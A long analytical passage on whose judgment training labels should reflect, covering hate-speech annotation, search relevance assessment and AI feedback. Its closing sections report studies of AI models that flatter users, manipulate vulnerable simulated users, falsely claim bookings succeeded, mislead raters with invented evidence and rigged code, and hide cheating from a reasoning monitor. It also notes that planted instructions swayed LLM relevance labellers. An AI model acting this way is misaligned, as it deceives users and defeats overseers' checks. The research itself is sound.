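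In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues tested how much the author matters. They selected tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet used a slur in a possibly non-derogatory way, but a toxicity program had scored it as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight different slurs. One template is about the importance of friendships between older and younger members of the group.

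Six transgender and non-binary annotators labelled the texts, with two annotators for each text. They judged every text twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that the author didn't. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful if a member of the group had written them, and 82.4% if an outsider had.

This gap is so large partly because Dorn and colleagues built it into their definition of harm. Nine of the 11 criteria for a harmful post applied only when the author was an outsider, including using a slur "in a pejorative way" and stereotyping a minority. The other two, causing someone reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, applied to everyone. They also removed 88 texts that one annotator labeled "harmful" and the other "not harmful". The study therefore shows that annotators from these communities can apply a rule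 that depends on the author's identity, but the two percentages are not a neutral measurement of how much identity matters.

In the exceptions, annotators seem to have used identity as a clue to the author's attitude and revised their judgment when the text offered a better clue. They were more likely to object to a member of the group who applied the slur to other people than to one who applied it to themselves. They were less likely to object to an outsider who was quoting someone, discussing the word, or defending the group against abuse.

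But identity may also matter in its own right. Some people think outsiders shouldn't use a reclaimed slur, however fond they are of the group. The study can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers varied who the author was but never told annotators what the author meant. They could have tested this by adding a condition in which the author was an outsider whom everyone in the conversation knew to be friendly.

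The five programs that Dorn and colleagues tested did badly. GPT-3.5 found 97% of the harmful texts by members of the group, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful. About 15.5% of the texts were harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have had nearly the same precision. Telling the language models that the author belonged to the group helped some of them a little. Adding worked examples with explanations helped more, and the best model, Llama 2, then reached a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.53. These models are very old, and current ones may be much better.

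A better model would still need information about who wrote the text. Some posts make this clear, for instance when the author refers to the group as "us", though the programs in this study mostly failed to use such clues. The post about the Pride parade doesn't reveal whether its author is gay. A platform could ask its users to declare their sexuality, but many would have good reasons to refuse, and anyone who wanted to use slurs freely could lie.

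### A fixed rule or a survey of opinion

Researchers disagree over who should label offence partly because they haven't decided what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers want to know what different people believe, so they encourage annotators to give their personal views. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write down one view in detail and train annotators to apply it, whether or not they agree with it.

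If two annotators apply the same rule and give different labels, at least one has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the researchers should fix the problem. If both give their personal views, the disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to record, though they can't easily tell it from carelessness.

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

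| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful** | 74% | 0.20 |
| **A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines** | 94% | 0.78 |
| **The same question about criteria, with only a short definition** | 73% | 0.15 |

The third group was supposed to be applying criteria, but its members agreed no better than people giving their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same tweets. Researchers who give annotators a one-sentence definition of hate speech are probably collecting personal views and mistaking them for applications of a rule. Röttger and colleagues think that most datasets have this problem and so are of little use for either purpose.

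High agreement in the second group shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but not that the rule is good. A company could get high agreement on a rule that banned every use of the word "queer", and its annotators would remove the balcony post. A written rule moves the decision from the annotators to its writers, and Röttger and colleagues warn that they may disregard minority views if they don't involve the people concerned. One advantage is that outsiders can read the rule and object to it, which they can't do with the unspoken opinions of 60 strangers.

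Researchers can make a rule easier to check by recording how annotators used it. *Let Guidelines Guide You (2024)* points out that annotators normally don't note which part of the guidelines led them to a label, and proposes that they record it with the label. Later users of the dataset could then find every post that annotators had removed because of its presumed intention, and check those labels separately.

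Rules don't help a bystander who can't see what is wrong with a post. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowd workers to moderate 30 posts, using the researchers' definitions of what to allow and what to block. Ten of the posts were subtly offensive. Without help, the workers judged about 57% of these correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When they also saw a sentence from the researchers explaining the stereotype behind a post, they got 64% right. About 60% of the workers who had no explanation failed to flag one post that stereotyped transgender people, and an explanation cut that figure by 18 percentage points.

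"Correct" here means that the workers agreed with the researchers, who chose only posts that at least two of them considered unambiguous. Liberal participants scored higher than conservative ones, perhaps because they noticed more, or perhaps only because they shared more of the researchers' opinions. Still, the results suggest that bystanders can learn to notice some of what they miss on their own. They don't necessarily have to leave the judgement to the target if someone who understands the offence explains it to them first.

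### Does it matter that he meant no harm?

The man on the balcony might protest that he meant his post kindly, so nobody should call it offensive. Whether this is a good defence depends on whether the label is supposed to record harm or blame.

The neighbour's distress came from the words on her screen, what she knew about the man, and what had once happened to her. She couldn't see his fondness, so it had no effect on how she felt. If a bigot had posted the same words from a similar account, she would have felt just as sick. So if a label is meant to identify posts that hurt people, the author's actual intention seems irrelevant, and the people who might be hurt are the best people to ask.

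People mind an insult more when they think someone meant it, so the neighbour would probably feel better if she learned about the flag. Her relief would come from her belief about the man's intention, and a convincing lie would comfort her just as much. Researchers who want to predict harm should therefore ask readers what they think the author intended, and they can do so without knowing whether the readers are right.

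The objection that hurt feelings alone can't justify removing a post is harder to answer. Almost any post about religion or politics will upset somebody. Kumar and colleagues found that very religious people and LGBTQ+ people both flag more than others do, and on some subjects these two groups must often be upset by opposite things. If every reader had a veto, a sermon against gay marriage and a joke about the sermon would both have to be removed. Someone has to decide whose distress counts and how much is too much, and collecting more labels won't settle that.

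Removing posts also causes harm. When programs wrongly flag African American English or reclaimed slurs, the people who lose their posts often belong to the groups moderation is meant to protect. Dorn and colleagues note that online spaces can be especially important to transgender and non-binary people who have little support where they live. Estimates of harm should include the harm to people whose posts are wrongly removed.

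Blame, unlike harm, depends on what someone chose to do. Someone who repeats an insulting word without knowing what it means has made a mistake, and the sensible response is to tell him. Someone who writes a vicious message that its target never reads has done the target no harm, but we would still think badly of him. A label for blame therefore needs evidence about the author's mind, even when that evidence makes no difference to the harm.

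Even people with good intentions can be at fault for taking a risk with somebody else's feelings, and *Counterman* treats threats in roughly this way. If the neighbour tells the man what the word means to her and he posts the same sentence the next day, he may still mean it fondly. But he knows it will hurt her, and he can't defend himself just by explaining what he meant. Blame depends on what authors wanted, what they knew, and perhaps what they should have found out.

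A practical objection to excusing people who meant no harm is that everyone will claim they meant none. Platforms can look for other evidence of intent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a history of abusive posts makes it more likely that the latest one was deliberate, and that earlier exchanges between the author and the target can also help. They acknowledge that requiring proof of intent would narrow the range of posts a platform could remove, but think a platform can more easily justify acting against deliberate harm.

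The two kinds of label suit different decisions. A platform could hide a post from the people it is likely to upset without accusing its author of anything, and ban an account only when there is good evidence that its owner knew what he was doing. This seems to me the natural extension of the distinction between a threat and a punishable threat, but many people would take the removal of a friendly post as an accusation, whatever the notice said. Datasets would also need separate labels for harm and blame, because a program can't learn the difference from a single "offensive" label.

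### The question for authors

None of the annotation studies in this section asked authors whether they had meant to offend. Dorn and colleagues used real tweets, but their annotators imagined the authors. In their review of datasets, Wang and colleagues recorded whether annotators read about intention, received context and identified the target, but not whether anyone had contacted the author.

A useful study would ask authors privately, soon after they posted and before anyone had complained, whether they meant to offend somebody and whether they realised that somebody might take offence. Researchers would then ask the people the posts were about whether they felt hurt, and have annotators label the same posts. Asking only about posts that had drawn complaints would be easier, but it would miss offence that targets did not report, and by then authors would have a reason to deny that they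 meant to offend.

Asking authors whether they meant to hurt anyone, or knew that they might, would show how much the argument about intention matters in practice. Suppose that 100 posts hurt their targets, and that 90 were written by people who meant to hurt them or knew that they might. Rules based on harm and rules based on blame would then pick out mostly the same posts, and platforms could choose whichever was easier to apply. If the figure were 30, a rule based on harm would remove 70 posts that a rule based on blame would leave up, because their authors had no idea that they were hurting anyone.

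## Do outside raters know what the user of a search engine or AI assistant wanted?

A search query is a very short text whose author wants something. Suppose the student who dislikes morning classes types "timetable change" into a search engine because she needs her university's form for moving to an afternoon group. Search companies hire people, usually called assessors, to label how relevant a web page is to a query. An assessor who doesn't know about the form might give full marks to an article about coping with a new timetable and low marks to the form. Raters who score an AI assistant's reply to somebody else's prompt have the same problem, because they have to guess what the prompt's author wanted.

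The student can label these results without much insight into her own mind, because she recognizes the form she was looking for when she sees it.

### Searchers and hired assessors

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three kinds of judge. "Gold" judges were experts who had thought up the search topics, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't, and "bronze" judges were non-experts who hadn't either. The three groups agreed poorly on which documents were relevant.

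Researchers mostly use such labels to rank search systems, and the rankings changed only slightly from one group of judges to another. A strict judge who marks every system down equally doesn't change their order. The paper's abstract has two versions, with opposite conclusions about the bronze judges. In the version on Microsoft's website, they "may not be able to substitute" for experts. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's record, which lists the paper under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), they may be able to, "with some caution". Both versions recommend gold judges.

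Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, ran a much larger test with Google's search results. They collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors had picked from their own search histories. For each query, the owner and up to five other assessors later saw two sets of ten results and chose the set they would prefer if they had typed the query. Nobody told the owners which queries were theirs.

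Most comparisons between authors and outsiders must assume the author is right. Chouldechova and Mease avoided this assumption by deliberately making one set of results worse, for instance by moving some of Google's best results down the page. They could then count how often query owners and non-owners picked the better set. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's test of whether self-reports are more accurate than an outsider's guesses.

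Owners favoured the better set more than non-owners did in all five comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The table shows how many assessments researchers would need to establish which set was better.

| Better set compared with worse set | Owners needed | Non-owners needed | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Results 12–20 or results 42–50, below the same top result** | 19 | 24 | Yes |
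| **Google's top ten, or the same with two high results swapped for two low ones** | 191 | 322 | Yes |
| **Google's top ten, or the same with results 11 and 12 near the top** | 60 | 60 | No |
| **Results 12–20, or the same with result 21 moved up, below the same top result** | 1,381 | 1,545 | No |
| **Google's top ten for the full query, or for the query without its third word** | 24 | 43 | Yes |

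The owners' advantage was small, even though the savings look impressive. Each choice scored 1 point for the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for the worse set. The owners' average score was at most 0.049 higher than the non-owners'.

Memory may explain part of the owners' advantage. Owners had already searched for the same thing on Google, so they might have recognised its original top ten. That would have helped them in three of the comparisons, including the two with the largest savings. In the first comparison, neither set matched what Google had originally shown, so the owners' advantage there is the best evidence that they understood their queries better.

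Chouldechova and Mease also tested a real change that Google was considering. Non-owners disliked it, while owners were roughly neutral. The owners' ratings were closer to how people had behaved when Google tried the change on live traffic. Chouldechova and Mease don't say what the change was, so readers can't check whether owners knew something relevant or were just less critical.

### Bing's labels from real searchers

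*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's search engine, Bing, uses searchers' own labels as the ground truth. Many of these labels come from employees and contractors, who label results during their ordinary searches, and others come from public feedback. Searchers mark results as good, neutral or bad at about the time they need them. Thomas and colleagues had about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one, and measured how often various labellers scored that one higher.

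| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Cost relative to typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | +28% | one-twentieth |
| **Microsoft employees** | +24% | 8 times |
| **Best crowd workers** | +19% | 5 times |

Thomas and colleagues don't publish the accuracy figures behind these percentages. But GPT-4 can't have been right more than 100% of the time, so if it was right 1.28 times as often as typical crowd workers, those workers matched the searchers' preferences on at most 78% of pairs (1 / 1.28).

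GPT-4 did well partly because it had help from the searchers. Thomas and colleagues tried many prompts and kept the one that best reproduced the searchers' labels. Bing's collection also includes descriptions of what people were looking for, and Thomas and colleagues expect labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries that lack such descriptions.

Thomas and colleagues published more detail about a second experiment, which used an older collection from TREC, a series of search-engine tests that NIST runs. The assessors for that collection had written the queries themselves. GPT-4 labelled 3,000 pairs of queries and documents, and its agreement with the assessors ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64, depending on which optional parts the prompt included. When they reworded the best prompt, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they couldn't tell from the wording which versions would do better.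 By comparison, the kappa between two groups of trained assessors in an earlier study was 0.52.

Having the model rate a page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score helped most, raising kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling it more about what the query's author wanted helped surprisingly little. A detailed account of what would count as relevant added 0.06, and a one-line description added 0.01. This may be because a query such as "hubble telescope achievements", unlike "timetable change", already makes its author's interest fairly plain.

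Thomas and colleagues also ranked 110 search systems, first with the assessors' labels and then with GPT-4's, and compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on how they scored the systems. When they instead ranked the 250 queries by how badly the systems had served them, tau was only 0.42 to 0.44. A company can therefore use labels like GPT-4's to choose the better search engine, but they are a poor guide to which searchers it failed.

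Outside raters can also share the same misunderstanding of a query, and collecting more labels won't correct it. Thomas and colleagues give the example of people who type a query to reach a particular website. If raters don't realise this, they won't reward a search engine for finding the site.

### When matching words pass for an answer

A model can also mistake a page that repeats the query for one that answers it. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) had nine models label 4,222 passages from newer TREC collections. NIST's assessors had judged 33% of these relevant, and most of the models labelled a higher share relevant. Command-R+, for example, labelled between 70% and 84% relevant, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o was closer to the assessors, at 32% to 41%.

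Many of the passages that models wrongly called relevant contained words from the query but didn't answer it. The passages GPT-4o wrongly called relevant contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected. Alaofi and colleagues also inserted query words into random or irrelevant passages, and found that this strongly influenced the models' labels. Inserting an instruction to label the passage relevant also influenced some of the models. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

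People can make the same mistake. Chouldechova and Mease describe an earlier study of queries about programming and biomedicine, in which general assessors paid too much attention to how prominently the query's words appeared, while subject experts judged more thoroughly. Raters of any kind may fall back on looking for matching words when they don't know what the author needed.

Models can also be too strict. In the experiment on the older TREC collection, GPT-4 called too few documents relevant, and 94% of its "relevant" labels were correct. That figure was high partly because two-thirds of the documents in the sample were relevant. If only a third had been, as in Alaofi and colleagues' data, the same error rates would have made it about 80%. Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, warn that models can be too lenient or too strict, and that a model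 or prompt that does well on one collection may not do well on another.

Assessors in the newer collections weren't given the need behind the query and had to infer it, as Schnabel, Trippas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment*. According to *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), newer collections often lack any description of what the query means, which leaves assessors free to interpret it. When a model and an assessor disagree about an ambiguous query, we can't tell which of them the searcher would have agreed with. The experiment with random passages doesn't have this weakness, because hardly any searcher wants a random passage with their query pasted into it.

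### What InstructGPT's labellers had to guess

Developers of AI assistants adopted the practice of using outside raters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the program's responses, mostly to prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed.

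OpenAI told the contractors to infer what each prompt's author wanted. Someone who wants a story about a frog might ask for one, supply two frog stories as examples, or type the opening of a story for the program to continue. The contractors had to recognise the same wish in all three. They were also supposed to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. That is sensible when nobody can ask the author, but it removes the prompts on which the author and the contractor were most likely to disagree.

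The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. This measures how consistent their guesses were, but no customer said whether they were right. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a customer might have meant something other than what a contractor inferred from the prompt.

AI companies now also collect judgments from users, for instance by asking them to rate a reply or choose between two. Users know what their prompts were for, but training a chatbot to win their approval causes other problems. Developers also have language models grade responses against written principles. Like the contractors, these models usually see only the conversation.

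### When users and outsiders rate the same conversation

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected ratings from users and outsiders. Crowd workers had 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, describing an emotional experience in half of them and asking about a topic such as the piano in the other half. They then rated each of their conversations from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much they liked it. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders read the whole exchange and rated it as if they were the user.

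The outsiders' average likeability rating for a conversation correlated with the user's at 0.35 for the factual conversations and 0.14 for the emotional ones. With about 50 conversations of each kind, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6 for the factual conversations and −0.1 to 0.4 for the emotional ones, so we can't conclude that the emotional ones were harder to judge. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave the conversation a 1, the lowest possible rating, while the outsiders gave it 3.67 on average.

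Some of the mismatch is noise, because the outsiders also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was below 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha for every question. If it had been exactly 0.25, the average of three ratings would have had a reliability of:

3 × 0.25 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5

An average that unreliable can't be expected to correlate with anything above about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5), and the actual correlations are well below that. Unless the outside raters' agreement with one another was far lower than 0.25 or the users' own ratings were very erratic, the users and the raters were probably responding to different things.

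One of those things may be the chatbot's style. Users who felt the chatbot talked like them tended to like the conversation, with correlations of 0.75 for the emotional conversations and 0.67 for the factual ones. But outsiders' ratings of the same similarity had no clear relationship with the users' ratings (−0.28 and 0.01). In one conversation about taxes, the chatbot opened with "Ah, taxes!" and kept ending its questions with "huh?", while the user began fairly formally and became more casual. The user rated the similarity at 2, and the outsiders rated it at 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adapt, while the outsiders noticed how alike the two sounded by the end. Users who enjoyed a conversation may also have given it high ratings for everything, including style.

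In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven Americans had 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money, religion and friends. For each reply, these users compared three versions: the original, one the chatbot wrote after learning what the user had wanted, and one the user wrote. In a small pilot, three annotators tried to predict the users' choices for seven of the conversations. The least accurate annotator was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and the most accurate was right 72%.

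Seven conversations are far too few to show how well outsiders do in general. The score is also hard to interpret, because two of the three comparisons for each reply included the participant's own version. If participants always preferred their own version, an annotator who could spot it would get those two comparisons right and guess the third correctly half the time, scoring 83% without understanding anything else about the participant.

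Lubrano and colleagues also tested 11 language models on all 200 conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, predicting 65% of the choices. Five of the models tended to rank the three versions in the reverse of the participant's order. This may be partly because nearly all the models preferred their own drafts to the participants' versions. Every model was better at answering yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot had done in a reply than about what the participant would have liked it to do.

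Most models didn't score better overall when given the participant's mood before the conversation and the results of personality and mental-health questionnaires. A general description of someone may not help much in predicting which of three replies they will like.

### Would a famous person like this answer?

In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome the shortage of information by choosing people about whom much is publicly known. They had GPT-4 invent questions that 50 famous people, such as Bernie Sanders, might ask an AI assistant, then pick the answer each person would like best. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices 78% of the time.

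Tang and colleagues didn't ask any of the famous people, so the 78% measures agreement between two outsiders' guesses. The model and the annotator probably relied on the same public image. If a politician is famous for wanting cheaper health care, both will expect him to like an answer that agrees, and they may well be right. But they could agree that he would like a long, earnest answer when he prefers short ones. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that GPT-4 approximates a third-person annotator's judgments better than those of the person concerned.

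They limited the problem by trying to leave out topics that the public record doesn't cover, such as the tennis player Serena Williams's politics, but most chatbot users have no public record.

### Missing information or different taste?

An outside rater can misjudge a response because they don't know something about the user or because they have different tastes. The assessor who marked down the university's form didn't know why the student was searching, and the student could have explained that in one sentence. But if she asked a chatbot to explain photosynthesis and found its jokes irritating, a rater who enjoyed the jokes could still give the reply a high score, even knowing exactly what she asked and why.

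In search, missing information is probably the larger cause. The people in Chouldechova and Mease's study chose between lists of web pages, and the query owners' main advantage was knowing what they had been trying to find. Knowing the subject can partly make up for not being the author. Chouldechova and Mease note that in the study by Bailey and colleagues, gold judges agreed more with silver judges than with bronze ones.

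Search companies could reduce this gap by asking some searchers to write a sentence about their purpose while they still remember it, and by showing assessors the searcher's location and previous queries, if the searcher agrees. The small benefit from descriptions in the TREC experiment suggests this would help mainly with ambiguous queries. Chouldechova and Mease expected the gap to grow as search engines personalized results, perhaps until labels from anyone but the searcher became useless for many experiments.

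Taste probably matters more in conversations with chatbots. Numaya and colleagues' outside raters could read everything the user had typed, but their ratings still predicted the user's own ratings poorly. Users may also have had aims they didn't state or been in a bad mood, and readers often misjudge authors' feelings. Neither Numaya and colleagues nor Lubrano and colleagues separated these causes.

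A rater probably needs examples of what someone has liked before to predict that person's taste, much as annotators' earlier labels helped the winning program in the Learning With Disagreements competition. Tang and colleagues found that a written summary of a famous person's preferences helped a small model more than the person's name did, though neither helped much unless the researchers also trained the model.

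Researchers could measure how much each cause contributes by having outsiders rate a conversation three times: first from the transcript alone, then with a note from the user about what they wanted, and finally with some of the user's ratings of other conversations as well. Any improvement at the second stage would come from information the transcript lacked, and any further improvement would come mostly from learning the user's taste. A separate group would have to rate the same conversations three times without any help, in case ratings improve with practice.

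Users would also need to rate some conversations twice, since their own ratings may be inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which assessors who saw a document again gave it the same label only 52% of the time. If users are that inconsistent about chatbots' replies, even a rater who knew everything about them would often predict the wrong label.

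## Which source serves better for teaching AI human values?

The student who hates morning classes asks a chatbot, "Write a message telling my flatmate she's ruined my term." The flatmate had talked her into the eight o'clock lecture. A company that wants its chatbot to give the best reply has to decide what "best" means here.

The student fairly clearly means her request seriously and wants a message she can send. Right now she wants her flatmate to feel bad, but after a night's sleep she might care more about keeping the friendship and moving to the afternoon group. The flatmate, who would have to read the message, might accept a complaint but not an insult. A chatbot could understand the request perfectly and still write something it shouldn't.

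The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew similar distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), where he separated following people's instructions from serving their intentions, informed preferences, interests or moral values. These distinctions matter for labelling because different people can supply the evidence. The student can report what she meant and what she wants now, and the flatmate can report what would hurt her. The student hasn't reflected yet, so any label for what she would endorse on reflection is a prediction, even if she makes it herself.

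Most training data mix these together. When a user clicks "thumbs up" or a hired rater prefers one reply to another, that single verdict could reflect any of them.

### The case for asking the person

The argument for learning values from first-person reports goes roughly like this:

1. Values belong to people, so a machine has to learn them from people.
2. Each person knows their own values better than anyone else does.
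3. So developers should ask people what they value and train AI on the answers.

It is hard to deny that values belong to people, but this gives the student authority only over her own, such as her wish for revenge or her wish to sleep until nine. The wish not to receive abuse belongs to the flatmate, so by the same argument the developer should ask the flatmate about it.

The claim that people know their own values best is harder to test. Research on introspection suggests that people report their intentions better than the causes of their choices, and values seem to involve both. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they want from an AI with what they reward in its replies. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people rated how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them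 in a reply. The participants then wrote their own prompts, received replies from up to four models at a time, and scored each reply from 1 to 100.

Chen and colleagues used simple programs to measure twelve features of 29,347 replies, then estimated how each feature related to the scores for replies to the same prompt. Length had the strongest association, although the survey didn't ask about it. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher when the other features were held constant. Lists and headings were associated with an increase of 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers with a decrease of 2.14.

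What people said they cared about had almost no relation to the measured features they favored in replies. Participants had also written short descriptions of themselves, but a reply's similarity to its reader's self-description didn't help predict which reply the reader would prefer, and including it lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

The measures were too crude to establish that people ask for facts but reward waffle. The one for factual and informative replies counted numbers and capitalised words, so a false answer full of dates would have scored well. The self-description test has a similar weakness. A woman who describes herself as a nurse and a vegetarian would probably like a good lentil recipe, even though it wouldn't resemble her description much.

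Chen and colleagues got a different result when they used people's impressions instead of these programs. They worked out how factual, safe or creative other participants had found each model. People who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that others had found strong on it. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality. So people seem to know something about what they value, even if they can't list the features that create a good impression.

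Participants found longer replies more factual and informative, and they may often have been right, since the median reply had only 57 words and a length limit cut off about one in eight mid-sentence. But a developer who trains a model on these scores rewards length directly. If readers are treating length as a sign of information, the model can learn to write longer replies that are no more informative.

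More specific reports were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their other conversations, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. This may only show that it helps to ask about the right thing, because none of the questions about priorities mentioned length.

Even the useful reports barely improved predictions. A program given no information about the individual put 65.8% of pairs of replies in the right order. Adding the best kinds of personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11. But participants had a median of only six conversations each, so there was little to learn from.

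These results support a weaker version of the claim about self-knowledge. People can say roughly what they value, but a developer shouldn't assume that they rate in line with those values, or that their ratings reflect their values more accurately than their statements do when the two conflict.

### The case for asking somebody else

Defenders of outside judges can appeal to their distance, consistency and concern for third parties. A rater who reads the furious student's request the next day doesn't share her anger, and can apply the same standard to her and to ten thousand other users. The rater also has no quarrel with the flatmate and can consider how the message would make the flatmate feel.

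An outside rater can help when anger distorts someone's judgement, but the rater also knows less about the facts. The rater may not know whether the two women insult each other affectionately every day, or whether the flatmate lied about when the other lectures were. Search assessors had the same problem when they didn't know why someone had typed a query. A close friend might be both calm and well informed, but companies mostly hire strangers as raters.

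Consistency is an advantage because a program can't learn a stable rule from labels that change with each user's mood. Detailed instructions can make labels consistent, as they did for the hate speech annotators in the study by Röttger and colleagues. But a model trained on such labels learns the values of whoever wrote the instructions. That seems fine for a rule against threats, which the people threatened would presumably support, but it is a poor way to find out whether the student would rather have a friend or an apology.

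Raters can be impartial between the student and her flatmate without caring much about either. But annotators' own racial attitudes predicted how offensive they found anti-Black posts. The flatmate would know better than a rater how the message would affect her, but she never sees the conversation, so the rater is the only person in the usual training process who could object on her behalf. That is a good reason to have raters and to give them a say over what the student may do to other people, but not over what the student should want for herself.

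All this assumes that the replies stay the same while people judge them. Training changes the replies to get better judgements, which causes problems for both sources.

### What happens when a model learns to please users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

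OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen without any change in what users like. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the share of the total score that comes from clicks, the totals are:

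honest reply: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w

Training favours the honest reply when *w* is below 0.43 and the flattering one when it is above. A developer who raised *w* from 0.4 to 0.5, expecting a slight change in tone, might instead change the model's character from honest to flattering.

OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of a sycophantic model. The model generally did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy.

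In this case, a few outsiders noticed a problem that users' approval had hidden. But they were experienced staff who knew OpenAI's aims well, unlike most hired raters, and several were more worried about tone than about sycophancy. User feedback also helped convince OpenAI to withdraw the update.

The account doesn't prove that the clicks caused the problem. OpenAI called it an early assessment, named several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and published no experiment that separated their effects. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with advice that people soon regret, but it wouldn't help a user who stays happy with flattery for years.

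In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to win approval from users simulated by another language model. Some of the trained models encouraged users' harmful habits, and some claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

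Spot checks could easily miss behaviour like this. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, someone who reads 30 random conversations has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of seeing none that involve one.

Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, and a company would normally combine user approval with other signals, as OpenAI did. But real people also reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated these replies as higher in quality. If the student reacted the same way, her flatmate would also be worse off, and her thumbs up would teach the model to flatter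 the next user.

### What happens when a model learns to please raters

Hired raters aren't the people being flattered, but a model can exploit their inability to check everything. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model towards replies that people prefer, on programming problems and questions about long passages. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

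After the training, people approved of more answers, but the answers weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about passages and 18 for the programs. Without being told to deceive anyone, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

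The time limits probably made people easier to mislead, and the models are now old. But Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because the tasks had known answers. If training made a chatbot more persuasive about whether the student should send her message, raters might increasingly approve of its advice even if the advice had got worse, and there would be no answer key to check it against.

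Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor worked well until the researchers penalised the second model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the second model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

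Users are more exposed to flattery than outside raters, who have less reason to enjoy it, but users often find out later whether the advice worked or the program ran. Raters usually see only the conversation, so they may never discover a convincing falsehood. Having outside judges check users' approval is only a partial fix. When Williams and colleagues had a language model veto bad replies during training, the veto sometimes reduced the manipulation and sometimes made it subtler.

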